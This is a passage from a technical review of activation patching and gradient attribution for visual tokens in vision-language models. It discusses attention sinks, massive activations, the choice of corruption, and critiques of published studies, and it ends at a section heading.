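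The evidence suggests that the strong sinks in newer models form in the language model. In one Qwen3-VL-8B example, a patch of sky enters the language model with an ordinary activation, which jumps in a single layer, block 16. The text sink's activation jumps at block 6. The visual jump also depends on the text sink. In nine of the ten models with massive visual activations, Ngnawé and colleagues prevented the jump on 75% to 100% of images by blocking the visual token's attention to the text sink.

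The encoder still influences which token becomes massive. In those nine models, 43% to 97% of the images with a massive activation had it in one of the 10% of visual tokens least similar to the rest of the image at the input. Moving that token's vector to another position one layer before the jump usually moved the massive activation too, so the token's content matters more than its position.

### What happened when researchers removed the sinks

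In most removal tests, the answers changed little, but there are important exceptions. The table includes KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities change and is zero if they don't.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues stop text tokens from attending to visual sinks | Little change in performance; blocking as many random visual tokens causes a significant drop |
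| Kang and colleagues move 60% of the attention on sinks to other visual tokens in all heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Scores on three benchmarks fall to zero |
| Fan and colleagues delete both kinds of sink from the input of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average score 52.7 before, 52.8 after |
| Zhang, Martin and colleagues remove the sink direction from visual keys in four models | Accuracy changes by at most 3 points; KL divergence 0.001 to 0.004 |
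| The same edit in three Gemma-4 models | KL divergence 0.03 to 0.53 |
| Ngnawé and colleagues suppress massive visual activations before they form in eight models | 1,599 of 1,600 yes/no answers stay the same |
| The same intervention in Pixtral-12B | Only 13% of captions stay the same, against 63% after removing a random direction |

In the four models that Zhang, Martin and colleagues edited successfully, the image sinks received 29% to 77% of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3% to 16% of that layer's attention output. Their value vectors are short and point in the same direction as the text sink's. When the image sinks lose their attention, most of it goes to the text sink, which also contributes very little.

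Little of the visual sinks' attention moves to the rest of the image when they are suppressed, because softmax redistributes it in proportion to the remaining weights. For example, if the text sink has 57% of the attention, the visual sinks 15% and all other tokens 28%, reducing the visual sinks' share to zero multiplies every remaining weight by 1/0.85. The text sink rises to 67%, as it did on average in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the other tokens rise to 33%. If the visual sinks had also held the text sink's 57%, the other tokens would have risen from 28% to 100%. The 80-fold increase in the earlier softmax example is therefore much less likely when a text sink is also available.

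In Gemma-4, the text sink is often out of reach because most layers attend only a limited distance back, and a long image can put the sink beyond that distance. Some visual tokens then act as sinks, but they carry values of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of those layers. Removing the sink direction from their keys changed the output even though it didn't clear the sinks from the attention map.

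The zero scores in LLaVA-1.5-7B are a poor measure of what visual sinks do. Kang and colleagues took attention from text sinks as well as visual ones and moved it to other visual tokens in every head, including heads unrelated to the image. When they changed only the heads that focus on the image, performance improved slightly. The zero scores show that many heads need a harmless token to attend to, but not that it has to be a visual token.

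Exact patching can also detect an effect when the answer doesn't change. If a model assigns two answers equal probability, a KL divergence of 0.004 corresponds to a change of about 0.18 in their logit difference. If it assigns one answer a probability of 99% and that probability falls, the same divergence corresponds to a change of about 0.8. Most answers would stay the same in both cases, but the larger change might put a token near the top of a patching result. The gap between scores and behaviour is clearer in Pixtral, where suppressing massive activations changed most captions but raised accuracy on a question-answering benchmark by 2.6 points.

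### What a patch puts in the sink's place

The effect of replacing a sink depends on the replacement. Ngnawé and colleagues report that, in Sun and colleagues' experiments on text-only models, setting massive activations to zero severely damaged performance, but setting them to their average value left it almost unchanged. The models evidently rely on the activations being present, but very little on their exact values for a given input.

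The effect of exact patching with a second image depends on whether the visual token is a sink in each image. If it is a sink in both, the patch replaces its vector with a similar one. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a relative patch difference of only 32%, so the effect may well be small and the gradient has a fair chance of estimating it. If the token is a sink only in the base image, the patch removes the sink. If it is a sink only in the second image, the patch creates one and overwrites whatever the token contained. Both of these patches change the vector's length by a large amount, and gradient attribution estimates such changes poorly. Their true effects can still be close to zero if the text sink absorbs the difference.

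Sinks often change position between images. Ngnawé and colleagues compared ordinary photographs with versions corrupted by noise, blur, compression, or changes in brightness and contrast. Across ten models, the corruption created a massive visual activation in 3,152 runs where there had been none, and removed one in 476 runs. When both versions had one, it was on a different token in 85% to 100% of cases in the three larger Qwen3-VL models, but in 6% to 14% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In nine of the ten models, a deliberately designed change of at most one brightness level in 255 per colour channel could also create or remove one. We can't tell from these tests how often repainting a car would do so, but experimenters can't assume that the sink stays on the same token just because two images look almost the same.

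A patch in an early layer can also determine whether a sink forms later. The layer that writes the massive activation responds roughly to the square of the token's alignment with one direction. If a patch raises the alignment from 0.05 to 0.5, its square grows by 0.2475, but the slope at the starting point predicts only 0.045. This can happen even if the token's norm is ordinary in both runs at the patched layer.

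Artificial replacements carry a similar risk. When Ngnawé and colleagues shrank the vectors in one quarter of the image to a tenth of their length, the massive activation moved into that quarter on 33% to 79% of the affected images in six models. Shrinking even a single token could have this effect. Vectors of zeros did not, so shrinking a token is not equivalent to deleting its content.

The way attention is computed can also affect whether a massive visual activation forms. In each of eight models, two standard methods that should be mathematically equivalent gave different outcomes in 2 to 35 of 200 runs. A researcher who uses one method for the exact patches and the other for the gradient may be comparing a base run that has a sink with one that doesn't.

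## What exact patching of visual tokens has shown

Researchers have mostly used exact patching in vision-language models to replace whole groups of tokens at once, such as all the visual tokens or all the text tokens, or to replace the final position. Replacing all the visual tokens often changes the model's answer. Replacing a single visual token may have a large effect or almost none, depending on the task and on how the experimenter altered the image. Gradient attribution estimates these effects, so its measured accuracy also depends on the task and the alteration.

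### Noise, another image or a small edit

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied why five models report objects that aren't in the image. They added Gaussian noise to every visual token as it entered the language model, with a standard deviation three times that of the clean embeddings. Accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. They then restored the clean run's output for one attention or MLP layer at a time.

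Noise leaves the token grid unchanged but gives the patch difference a very large norm. If the coordinates of the embeddings average about zero, the noise has three times the norm of a typical token, and the noisy vector has √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times the norm of the clean one. Noise disturbs high-norm tokens the least relative to their size, so a rare token with ten times the typical norm changes by only 30% of its own norm.

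Noise also causes a problem for the gradient estimate. If the clean run is the base run, the patch difference at the layer where the noise enters is the noise itself. The estimate is proportional to that noise, so it averages to zero over many draws for every token, however much the token matters. If the noisy run is the base run, the gradient also depends on the noise, so the estimates need not average to zero. For the earlier toy score, a weighted sum of normalized coordinates, they average about 42% of the true effect.

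In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) compared noise with pairs of real images that differ in one labelled respect, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass. In the older models BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, the MLPs in the middle layers appeared important with image pairs, while only the last layers did with noise. Noise doesn't always have this effect, since Liu and colleagues used it and found important components at many depths. Liu and colleagues restored whole layer outputs in newer models, whereas Golovanevsky and colleagues patched individual text positions.

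The backgrounds of such image pairs can also differ. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider this harmless because vision encoders recognise objects in varied surroundings. That is reasonable when patching text positions, but in a sweep over visual tokens, each token that covers changed background has its own patch difference. Golovanevsky and colleagues also generated pairs with an image editor, which gave similar results but sometimes added artifacts such as extra fingers.

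Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, keep more of the image fixed. A segmentation model outlines the object the question is about, and an image editor repaints only that region. They discard the roughly 10% of edits that fail or change other parts of the image, and keep only pairs for which the model answers correctly on the original image and wrongly on the edited one. This guarantees that the edit affects the answer, but it excludes images on which the model still answers correctly after the edit. They patch the altered tokens as a group. Because vision encoders mix information across the image, patching only the repainted region doesn't transfer the whole difference between the two images.

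The following table compares the options, including mirrored photographs, which researchers use for questions about left and right.

| Altered input | Patch difference | Token grid | Sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, three standard deviations | About three times a typical token's length | Unchanged | Encoder outliers stay in place, but sinks that form later may not |
| Photograph of a different object | Large on most tokens | The same only if both images have the same size or the model resizes them | Likely to move |
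| Mirrored photograph | Large wherever the two halves differ | Unchanged | Likely to move with the content |
| One object repainted | Largest on the object, smaller elsewhere | Unchanged | Can move even after a tiny change |

The last column is mostly inference from Ngnawé and colleagues' finding that a token's content matters more than its position. Experimenters need to check for sinks in both runs of every pair.

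### The colour of a blue banana

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, used repainted objects to study what happens when an image contradicts what a model expects. Shown a blue banana, a model may answer "blue" or "yellow". They ran each model on the blue banana, inserted activations from a run on an ordinary yellow one, and counted how often the answer flipped from the colour in the image to the expected colour. They patched a single layer, chosen to be roughly where the seen colour overtakes the expected one in a readout of the last position. That layer was 36% to 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model.

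The repainted pairs gave much smaller patch differences than noise does. Three quarters of the way to the patched layer, the average cosine similarity between the two runs ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 across models. If the vectors have equal length, the patch difference is 21% to 45% of that length. The similarity is a single figure per image pair, so it can't show whether a few tokens changed much more than the rest.

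Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched 100 pairs in each of nine models. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped in five of them.

| Model | All tokens | Visual tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across all nine models, patching the text tokens flipped 0 to 2% of answers and patching the last position flipped 0 to 1%. The visual tokens alone had 97% to 101% of the full effect in seven models, but only 81% in InternVL2-8B and 70% in Qwen2-VL-7B. (The 101% comes from one extra flip.)

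Replacing every vector at any one layer should reproduce the other run's answer, so the figures for all tokens provide little information about the patched layer. The rate is below 100% mainly because some models had already answered "yellow" for the blue banana or gave a third answer. Comparing the figures for visual tokens with those for all tokens is more informative.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing both the visual and text tokens flipped 25 more answers than replacing the visual tokens alone, although replacing only the text tokens flipped none. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that this model moves some visual information into text positions. If so, the text tokens have an effect too small to change the answer by itself, which a logit difference could detect but a flip rate can't.

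Whether last-token patching fails also depends on the layer. The model computes its logits from the last position's final-layer vector, so replacing that vector must reproduce the other run's answer. The experiment therefore shows that, at the patched layer, the last position did not yet contain all the image information needed for the answer.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used last-token patching successfully on similar images, but changed the question instead of the image. One prompt asked for the colour of the strawberry shown, and the other for the colour a strawberry usually is. When the image precedes the question, as in Qwen2.5-VL, the visual tokens are identical in both runs, so patching them has no effect. Across five models, most of the effect of patching the last position built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52% to 76% of the way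 through the network. The right positions to patch therefore depend on what differs between the two runs.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

The last position can get visual information directly, by attending to the visual tokens, or indirectly, through the question's tokens. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested which route models use, mainly in Qwen3-VL-4B. They kept the question fixed and changed the image so that the correct answer changed. The images were drawings of coloured shapes, photographs of different objects, and mirrored photographs.

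One test replaced the question tokens at every layer with those from the second image's run and left the visual tokens unchanged, so the question tokens and visual tokens supported different answers. The table shows how often the model followed the question tokens.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3% |
| State how two objects are positioned relative to each other | 98% | 91% |
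| State where one object is in the image | 0% | 90% |

The model used the direct route to name objects and the route through the text to judge spatial relations. For the position of a single object, the route depended on the kind of image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a photograph the model may first have to find the object among distractors. Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the text route, with similar accuracy, but paraphrasing the question did not change the main route.

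Patching one layer at a time shows where the information moves. The visual tokens kept a strong effect on object naming deep into the network, but they lost their effect on spatial relations in the middle layers, after the information had moved to the question's tokens. A visual token at layer 20 may therefore have no effect on the answer to a spatial question even if the model relied on that token at layer 5. A benchmark that pools all layers would include many of these near-zero effects.

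These results also explain most of the apparent conflict with the banana experiment. Naming a colour is similar to naming an object, and the text tokens had almost no effect on naming in either study. Wang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations, and found that the model relied on the visual tokens in the early layers and on the question's tokens in later ones.

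The corruption method can change which route appears to matter. Salazar and colleagues also replaced the image with uniform noise and inserted the question's tokens from the original run. On drawn shapes, the model then named the object correctly every time, although the same kind of patch had never changed its answer when the base image showed a different shape. On photographs, it was right 82% of the time. The text tokens carry enough information to answer, but the visual tokens determine the answer when the two conflict, and replacing the image with noise removes the conflict.

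Blocking attention gives a similar result. When the last position could not attend to the visual tokens at any layer, accuracy changed by less than four percentage points on every task, even those for which the model normally uses the direct route. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy on spatial relations in photographs by 35 points. Salazar and colleagues conclude that such interventions can reveal what a model is able to do instead of what it normally does. A gradient computed on the normal run describes the effects of small changes to that run, so it may be a poor predictor of a switch to the other route.

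One of their results also shows that the choice of score can mislead. With noise as the base image, inserting the text tokens for the position of a drawn shape restored only 8% of the correct answer's probability. The model was answering "center", which was not an accepted answer, but it still ranked the correct position highest among the four accepted ones every time.

### Small effects that add up to a large one

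Some single tokens have large effects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects, using images in which one object fills a single token. Copying that token's middle-layer activation from an image with two objects into an image with one changes the predicted count from one to two. The reverse patch changes it from two to one.

Patching all of an object's tokens does not always change the model's answer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes patches on images of two squares, in a task that depends on their left-to-right order. Swapping the tokens of the two squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the whole left and right strips of the image, including the background, did. The paper attributes this to order information that the vision encoder spreads over background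 tokens. The results are averages over 100 image pairs, and similar patterns appeared with other objects and models. Because the strips contain many more tokens than the squares, patching the background without the squares would be a useful control.

An accurate estimate for each token can therefore still be wrong about an object. Suppose the car covers 50 visual tokens, each of which carries its colour. Let x be the share of tokens that indicate red minus the share that indicate blue, and let the score level off at both ends:

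M = 4 tanh(3x).

x is 1 when all 50 tokens are red. Turning one token blue reduces x to 0.96 and lowers the score by 0.0053. The gradient estimate of that drop is 0.0047, which is 11% too small. Turning all 50 blue lowers the score by 7.96, but the gradient estimates add up to only 0.24, about 1/34 of the actual drop. The exact single-token effects add up to only 0.27. The gradient closely approximates each token's exact effect here, but neither method measures the effect of the whole car when applied one token at a time.

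The sum of individual effects can also be larger than the joint effect. Liu and colleagues restored groups of attention and MLP outputs together and found that the joint effect was 0.07 to 0.69 times the sum of the absolute individual effects, with an average of 0.32. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that several components carry the same information. In their noisy base run, little visual evidence competes with a restored component, so each one can have a large effect alone, and restoring the others adds little. Their components also lie in different layers, and restoring an early one may partly restore later ones. The 0.32 average may therefore not apply to visual tokens within a single layer.

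When any one of several tokens is enough for the answer, the sum of their individual effects overstates the joint effect of restoring them and understates the joint effect of corrupting them. Researchers who add up token effects over an object therefore need to check the sum by patching all of those tokens together in the same direction.

### How many tokens to patch at once

The 1,120-pixel image gives 1,600 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers. Patching the tokens jointly in the residual stream, one layer at a time, takes 28 patched runs, while patching each token separately takes 44,800.

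| Tokens replaced together | Runs for 28 layers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 28 | Can't show which part of the image matters |
| Each of ten object regions | 280 | Misses information about an object that lies outside its outline |
| Each block of 4 by 4 tokens | 2,800 | Can split an object, or mix a sink with ordinary tokens |
| Each single token | 44,800 | Misses effects that need several tokens |
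| Each pair of tokens | 35.8 million | Still misses effects that need three or more |

Patching the whole image is a sensible first step. If this has little effect at some layer, the model has probably already moved the information elsewhere, or the two images don't differ in a way that matters for the question. In either case, small single-token effects at that layer are unsurprising. If patching the whole image has a large effect but patching any single token does not, the information is probably spread across many tokens, and the researcher should patch larger groups of them.

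*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses still larger interventions. It replaces the activations of the image tokens, the text tokens or both with averages, over a range of layers that grows from either end of the network. This shows how sensitive the model is to losing a whole stream of tokens, but a cumulative patch can't isolate the effect of one layer.

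A segmentation mask determines which tokens to replace for an object region. Tokens on the boundary contain both object and background, so repeating the patch with a slightly larger mask is helpful. Patching all visual tokens except the region is also useful. For example, the base run might show a red car and the other run a blue one. If replacing the car's tokens changes the answer to "blue", those tokens are enough to change it. If replacing all the other visual tokens also changes the answer to "blue", the colour was also available outside the car, and a heat map confined to the car would be incomplete. Running both tests at every layer takes 56 runs.

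The same patches can test the gradient estimate for a whole region, such as the car. The researcher sums the estimates over the car's tokens and compares the total with the effect of replacing all those tokens at once. Comparing the tokens one by one doesn't test a claim about the whole car. If the region contains a high-norm token or a sink, the researcher also needs to patch the region at each layer with that token left unchanged. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the effect came from the car or from a single token that happened to lie on it.

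## Direct comparisons in vision and multimodal models

No published study appears to have compared exact patching with attribution patching one visual token at a time, in Qwen2.5-VL or any other vision-language model. The closest test compares the two methods, but it patches the part of a robot-control model that generates movements and changes the instruction instead of the image. Several other studies use images, but they compare different quantities or whole groups of tokens.

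### Two robot-control models

Wulff and Cangelosi tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which output robot movements based on camera images and a written instruction. In both, a vision-language model encodes the images and the instruction, and an action module turns random noise into a sequence of movements. Wulff and Cangelosi patched only the action module, whose tokens represent movements, not pieces of an image.

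GR00T's action module has 32 layers, which alternate between attention to the vision-language model's output and attention among the module's own tokens. The action module of π0.5 instead shares its attention layers with the vision-language model. In both models, the patch replaced the activation just after a layer's attention output.

The inputs were 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of ten robot tasks. The clean and corrupted runs used the same images, but the corrupted run changed the instruction in one of five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing a word with a more general term, changing "left" to "right", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or removing the instruction. Patching copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted run.

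At each step, the action module predicts a velocity, the direction and speed that would turn the noise into the demonstrated movement. The score was the loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted and correct velocities, so a negative effect means the patch improved the prediction.

| Model | Points compared | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 98 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
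| π0.5 | 63 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without changed directions | 54 | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The reported p-values imply the number of points in each correlation. These counts are consistent with 14 layers in GR00T and 9 in π0.5, each under seven corruptions, if noun and verb changes count separately. Each point would then be an average over many time steps. The high correlations for GR00T mean that the gradient identifies the layers and corruptions that matter on average, but the estimate could still be poor for a single time step or token.

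Three decimal places overstate the precision of the π0.5 result. If the 63 points were independent, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation would run from −0.16 to 0.33, but they come from the same nine layers and are not independent. Even the upper end of that interval is far below GR00T's 0.946.

### Why the estimate may have failed in π0.5

Most of the estimates for π0.5 were too small. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor would not change the correlation, so the factor must have varied a great deal between layers and corruptions.

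Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the approximation gets worse further from the output because more nonlinear steps follow the patch. Their results don't fit this explanation well. They report the largest discrepancies in early layers, but they also write that, apart from changed directions, the estimate follows exact patching reasonably well in early layers and falls increasingly short in later ones. The GR00T results don't fit it well either, because the two methods agree in the first third of a 32-layer module, where the effects are largest and more than twenty layers follow.

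Wulff and Cangelosi also suggest that changed directions cause a threshold or saturation effect. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, the estimates for changed directions were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. The exact effects were at least 38 times as large and had the opposite sign. The estimates for these layers were clearly wrong, but they don't explain the overall result. Excluding the changed directions barely changed the Pearson correlation. It raised the Spearman correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which Wulff and Cangelosi count as an improvement, but the interval for the new value runs from about zero to 0.49 and includes the original value.

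The squared loss is another suspect, because it is curved even if the network is perfectly linear. Let e be the difference between the predicted and the correct velocity, and let the patch change the prediction by d. If d depends linearly on the patch, then

true effect = 2e · d + ‖d‖²,

estimate = 2e · d.

The error, meaning the true effect minus the estimate, is ‖d‖², which is never negative. A patch that completely repairs the prediction has d = −e, so its true effect is −‖e‖² and its estimate is −2‖e‖², twice the true size. The loss alone can't turn a slightly positive estimate into a strongly negative effect, because that would require a negative error. By this argument, the sign reversals come from the network itself or from a mismatch between the two calculations.

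However, this depends on the signs in the plots. In the paper's formulas, a negative effect means the clean activation lowers the loss. But Wulff and Cangelosi explain negative estimates in late layers as cases where the corrupted instruction helps. If the plotted signs were the reverse of the formulas, the loss could produce the whole pattern, because it is almost flat near a correct prediction and any large change from there raises it. A score such as a logit difference would avoid this ambiguity, but these models output movements rather than words.

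The length of the patch difference, ‖δ‖, could also matter, but the study doesn't measure it. It reports centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one run match those in the other. By that measure, π0.5 changed less than GR00T under several corruptions, the opposite of what one would expect if long patch differences were the cause. But CKA is a poor substitute for ‖δ‖ because it first subtracts the average activation. A corruption that moves every activation by the same vector therefore leaves CKA at exactly 1, however long that vector is.

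The failure in π0.5 therefore has no established cause. Wulff and Cangelosi also treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis, since the two models differ in more than how they receive the instruction. Their finding that agreement depends on the model is much better supported, because they tested both models with the same kinds of corruption and the same type of score. A good result in one vision-language model may therefore not carry over to another.

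### Patching image patches in vision transformers

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, patched visual tokens in image classifiers, which have no language model, and compared the results with gradient methods. For each image patch, they copied its activations in the first two thirds of the layers into a run on a blank white image, and recorded the probability of the correct class. A high probability means that the patch is enough to suggest the class.

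Two tests measured how well each method ranked the pixels. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and averages the class probability as pixels are removed, so a good ranking gives a low value. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and averages the class probability as pixels are restored, highest-ranked first, so a good ranking gives a high value. The table shows insertion minus deletion, in percentage points, for four large classifiers.

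| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| Input × gradient | −5.5 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 12.9 |
| Input × gradient, corrected | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |

Grad-CAM weights a layer's features by their gradients. Input × gradient is the closest relative of attribution patching, because multiplying an activation by its gradient estimates the effect of setting it to zero, apart from the sign. (The version in the table leaves out the first few layers.) The corrected version changes how gradients flow back through nonlinear layers. It raised the score in all four models, by 9 to 25 points, so those layers seem to account for much of the plain gradient's weakness. The gain was smallest in DINOv2, an encoder known for its high-norm patches, but Izadi and colleagues didn't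 separate patches by norm, and one model is too few to link the smaller gain to those patches.

Activation patching had the best deletion score in all four models, though in DeiT3 its lead over Grad-CAM was within the margin of error. The deletion test should favor the gradient methods, because it starts from the full image, where they take their gradients, while the patching scores come from a blank image. On the insertion test, which starts from an image closer to blank, patching's advantage was smaller, and in DeiT3 the corrected gradient did better.

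Izadi and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. For activation patching, it did in 73%, 74%, 41% and 83% of images, in the order of the table, compared with 50%, 56%, 44% and 70% for Grad-CAM. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 128 images, so Grad-CAM's lead in DINOv2 is only three images.

None of these scores measures how well a gradient predicts the exact effect of one token. Several features of the experiment stand in the way:

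- The patch covers a block of 3 by 3 tokens. Two neighbouring blocks share six of their nine tokens, so their scores can't show which token matters. Patching a single token gave the worst results of the four block shapes tested, probably because one token in a blank image carries too little information to suggest a class.
- The blank image's other tokens never respond to the patch. Only the class token, from which the model reads its answer, and the patched tokens go through further computation. This lets the method score all patches together in one pass, but it leaves out every effect that passes through other parts of the image. Exact patching as defined here would recompute those tokens too.
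- The gradients come from a different run. To estimate the effect of this patch, attribution patching would need the gradient in the blank image's run, multiplied by the difference between the two activations.

The location check can also mislead because tokens outside the object can affect the output. *Where To Look?* (2026) traced the effects of visual tokens in several vision-language models, including a Qwen2.5 model, and found that tokens with a strong effect on the output did not consistently lie on the object in question. A gradient map that highlights the background may therefore be correct.

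### Gradients against masked regions

The only figures that compare a gradient with measured effects of image content in current vision-language models come from Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*. They tested four models that write out their reasoning, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on tasks ranging from geometry problems to website screenshots. They divided each image into regions, typically 16 to 128. To measure a region's effect, they blocked later tokens from attending to it in every layer and head, then recorded the drop in the log-probability of the text the model had written.

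The gradient of the output with respect to the pixels had an average rank correlation with these effects of 0.62 to 0.64, depending on the model. Attention weights reached about 0.40, and a method that modifies the backward pass through attention reached about 0.70 in the three Qwen, GLM and MiMo models. Random scores reached about 0.3, so the gradient was only about 0.3 above chance. The random baseline may be this high because hiding more regions lowers the probability whatever the scores are.

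We can't use the correlation to estimate how well attribution patching would do. A pixel gradient has to pass through the vision encoder, which adds nonlinear steps that a patch inside the language model avoids. It also isn't multiplied by the difference between the original and patched activations. Masking a region is a harsher change than replacing its content with that of a similar image. These differences should make agreement worse. Comparing regions instead of single tokens may make it better, though, if errors on neighbouring tokens cancel or if the error on a sink token is hidden within its region.

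### Circuits from integrated gradients

In vision-language models, attribution patching has mainly been used to find circuits. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked why these models answer questions about a text better than questions about an equivalent image. They compared the circuits for five pairs of tasks, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list, in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Their circuits consist of attention heads and single neurons at particular positions. These were too numerous for exact patching, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients.

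For each prompt they chose another prompt with a different answer and recorded a component's activation in both. They then blended the input embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, from one fifth of the original to the whole of it, and ran the model on each blend. The score is

|(other activation − original activation) · average gradient over the five blends|.

Five forward and backward passes give the scores of all components at once, but every token changes along the path, whereas an exact patch changes only one component. Zhang and Wang used a different calculation for attention heads, integrating along each head's own path.

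In the earlier example, the score is a₁a₂ and both coordinates go from 0 to 1. Replacing a₁ alone has no effect, and the ordinary gradient for a₁ is correctly 0. But the blends also change a₂, which takes the values 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the estimated effect of a₁ is 0.4. With more blends, the estimate approaches 0.5 instead of the true effect of 0, because the method averages over changes to a₂ that the exact patch never makes.

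Another drawback of the path is that a blend of two images' embeddings doesn't correspond to any real image. A small change to an image can create or remove a massive activation, so the five gradients may come from runs with different sinks, including some that neither image has.

### Why a faithful circuit can contain wrong token scores

Nikankin and colleagues checked their circuits with real interventions. They kept the highest-scoring components, replaced the activations of all the others with those from the other prompt, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. A score of 100% means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0% means it does no better than a model with every component replaced. They found the circuits on three quarters of the prompts, tested them on the rest, and for each task kept the smallest circuit that scored above 80%.

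The circuits for images contained 3% to 20% of all components and scored between 80% and 95%. In Qwen2-VL-7B they contained 3% to 10%, compared with 1% to 5% for text. The gradient must have found many of the components that matter, since a small part of the model reproduced most of its behaviour on new prompts. But the result depends only on which components are in the circuit, so shuffling their scores or multiplying half of them by ten would not change it as long as the same components stayed in.

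A circuit can also pass the test without the most important token. Suppose a logit difference of 10 is the sum of 1.5 from one sink token and 0.085 from each of 100 ordinary tokens. A circuit that contains all the ordinary tokens but not the sink keeps 8.5 of the 10, or 85%, which clears the threshold even though the sink contributes nearly 18 times as much as any other token. A circuit can just as easily include useless components, because the test doesn't penalize them.

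Redundancy makes the test even easier to pass, since a token can be left out without lowering the result if its information is also available elsewhere. The score also doesn't show whether a circuit mixes several mechanisms. In a text experiment, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for a circuit in GPT-2 using an equal mixture of two unrelated tasks. The circuit was 63% faithful on both, although a circuit found using only one of the tasks had a negative score on the other.

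Nikankin and colleagues also averaged each component's scores over prompts by position, which is unreliable when the content at a position varies between images. Arithmetic was the exception because every image had the sum printed in the centre. It also had the smallest visual circuits in all three models. The fixed layout may have contributed to their small size, though arithmetic also needed few components when the sum was given as text.

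One of their experiments tests the components at image positions separately. When they replaced those components with the ones found at the corresponding text positions, the circuit did no better than with random components at the image positions. The gradient had evidently identified heads and neurons that process images. But for this swap they ignored positions and kept each chosen component at every image token, so the result doesn't show which tokens matter.

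### Estimates for single visual tokens

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, do score individual visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL with a gradient. Their aim is to delete unimportant tokens and save computation. They define a token's importance as the change in the output when a mask vector replaces it, and approximate this because the exact calculation would take separate forward passes for every token. If v is the token's vector and g the gradient of the log-likelihood at v, their basic score is the length of the vector of products,

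√(Σ(gᵢvᵢ)²).

Attribution patching would instead sum the products, so positive and negative ones can cancel. If the products are 3 and −3, the estimated effect of setting the token to zero is 0, which is also the true effect when the model's output is linear in the token's activations. The length of the vector (3, −3) is 4.24, so the length-based score measures something other than the effect of removing the token, even in the linear case.

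Zheng and colleagues state that the error of their score is at most half the largest curvature times ‖v‖², plus smaller terms. The example contradicts this, since a linear score has no curvature but the error is 4.24. The bound does hold for the ordinary sum of products, where the permitted error is a hundred times as large for a token with ten times the norm. Zheng and colleagues expect the curvature to be small because a well-trained model is near a minimum of its loss. But training reaches that minimum by adjusting the model's weights, so the loss need not be flat when a token's vector changes.

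They report that the full method, which adds a correction for associations between image and text, can remove up to 94.4% of the visual tokens with similar or better performance. That is the right test for a method meant to save computation. But if many tokens carry the same information, very different selections could perform equally well, so good performance after pruning doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

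Other multimodal work uses one of the two methods without comparing them on each token. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) replaces all visual tokens with an average token and uses attribution patching to rank attention heads. The top-ranked heads attend to relevant regions, unlike the bottom-ranked ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) intervenes directly on groups of features. In one example, suppressing the features for Mars and activating those for Earth changed the output accordingly. This confirms that the group has an effect, but doesn't show how much each visual token contributes to it.

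The compute needed to test tokens individually explains part of the gap. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) evaluates token scores for vision-language models by blurring the matching parts of the image. It tests tokens in groups, citing the compute needed to run one forward pass per token. It sorts the tokens by score and blurs them in at most 20 steps. With 1,600 visual tokens and 20 steps, each step would cover 80 tokens. An estimate that ranked the most important token 80th instead of first would get the same result, because both ranks fall within the first step.

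## Screening with gradients and checking outliers exactly

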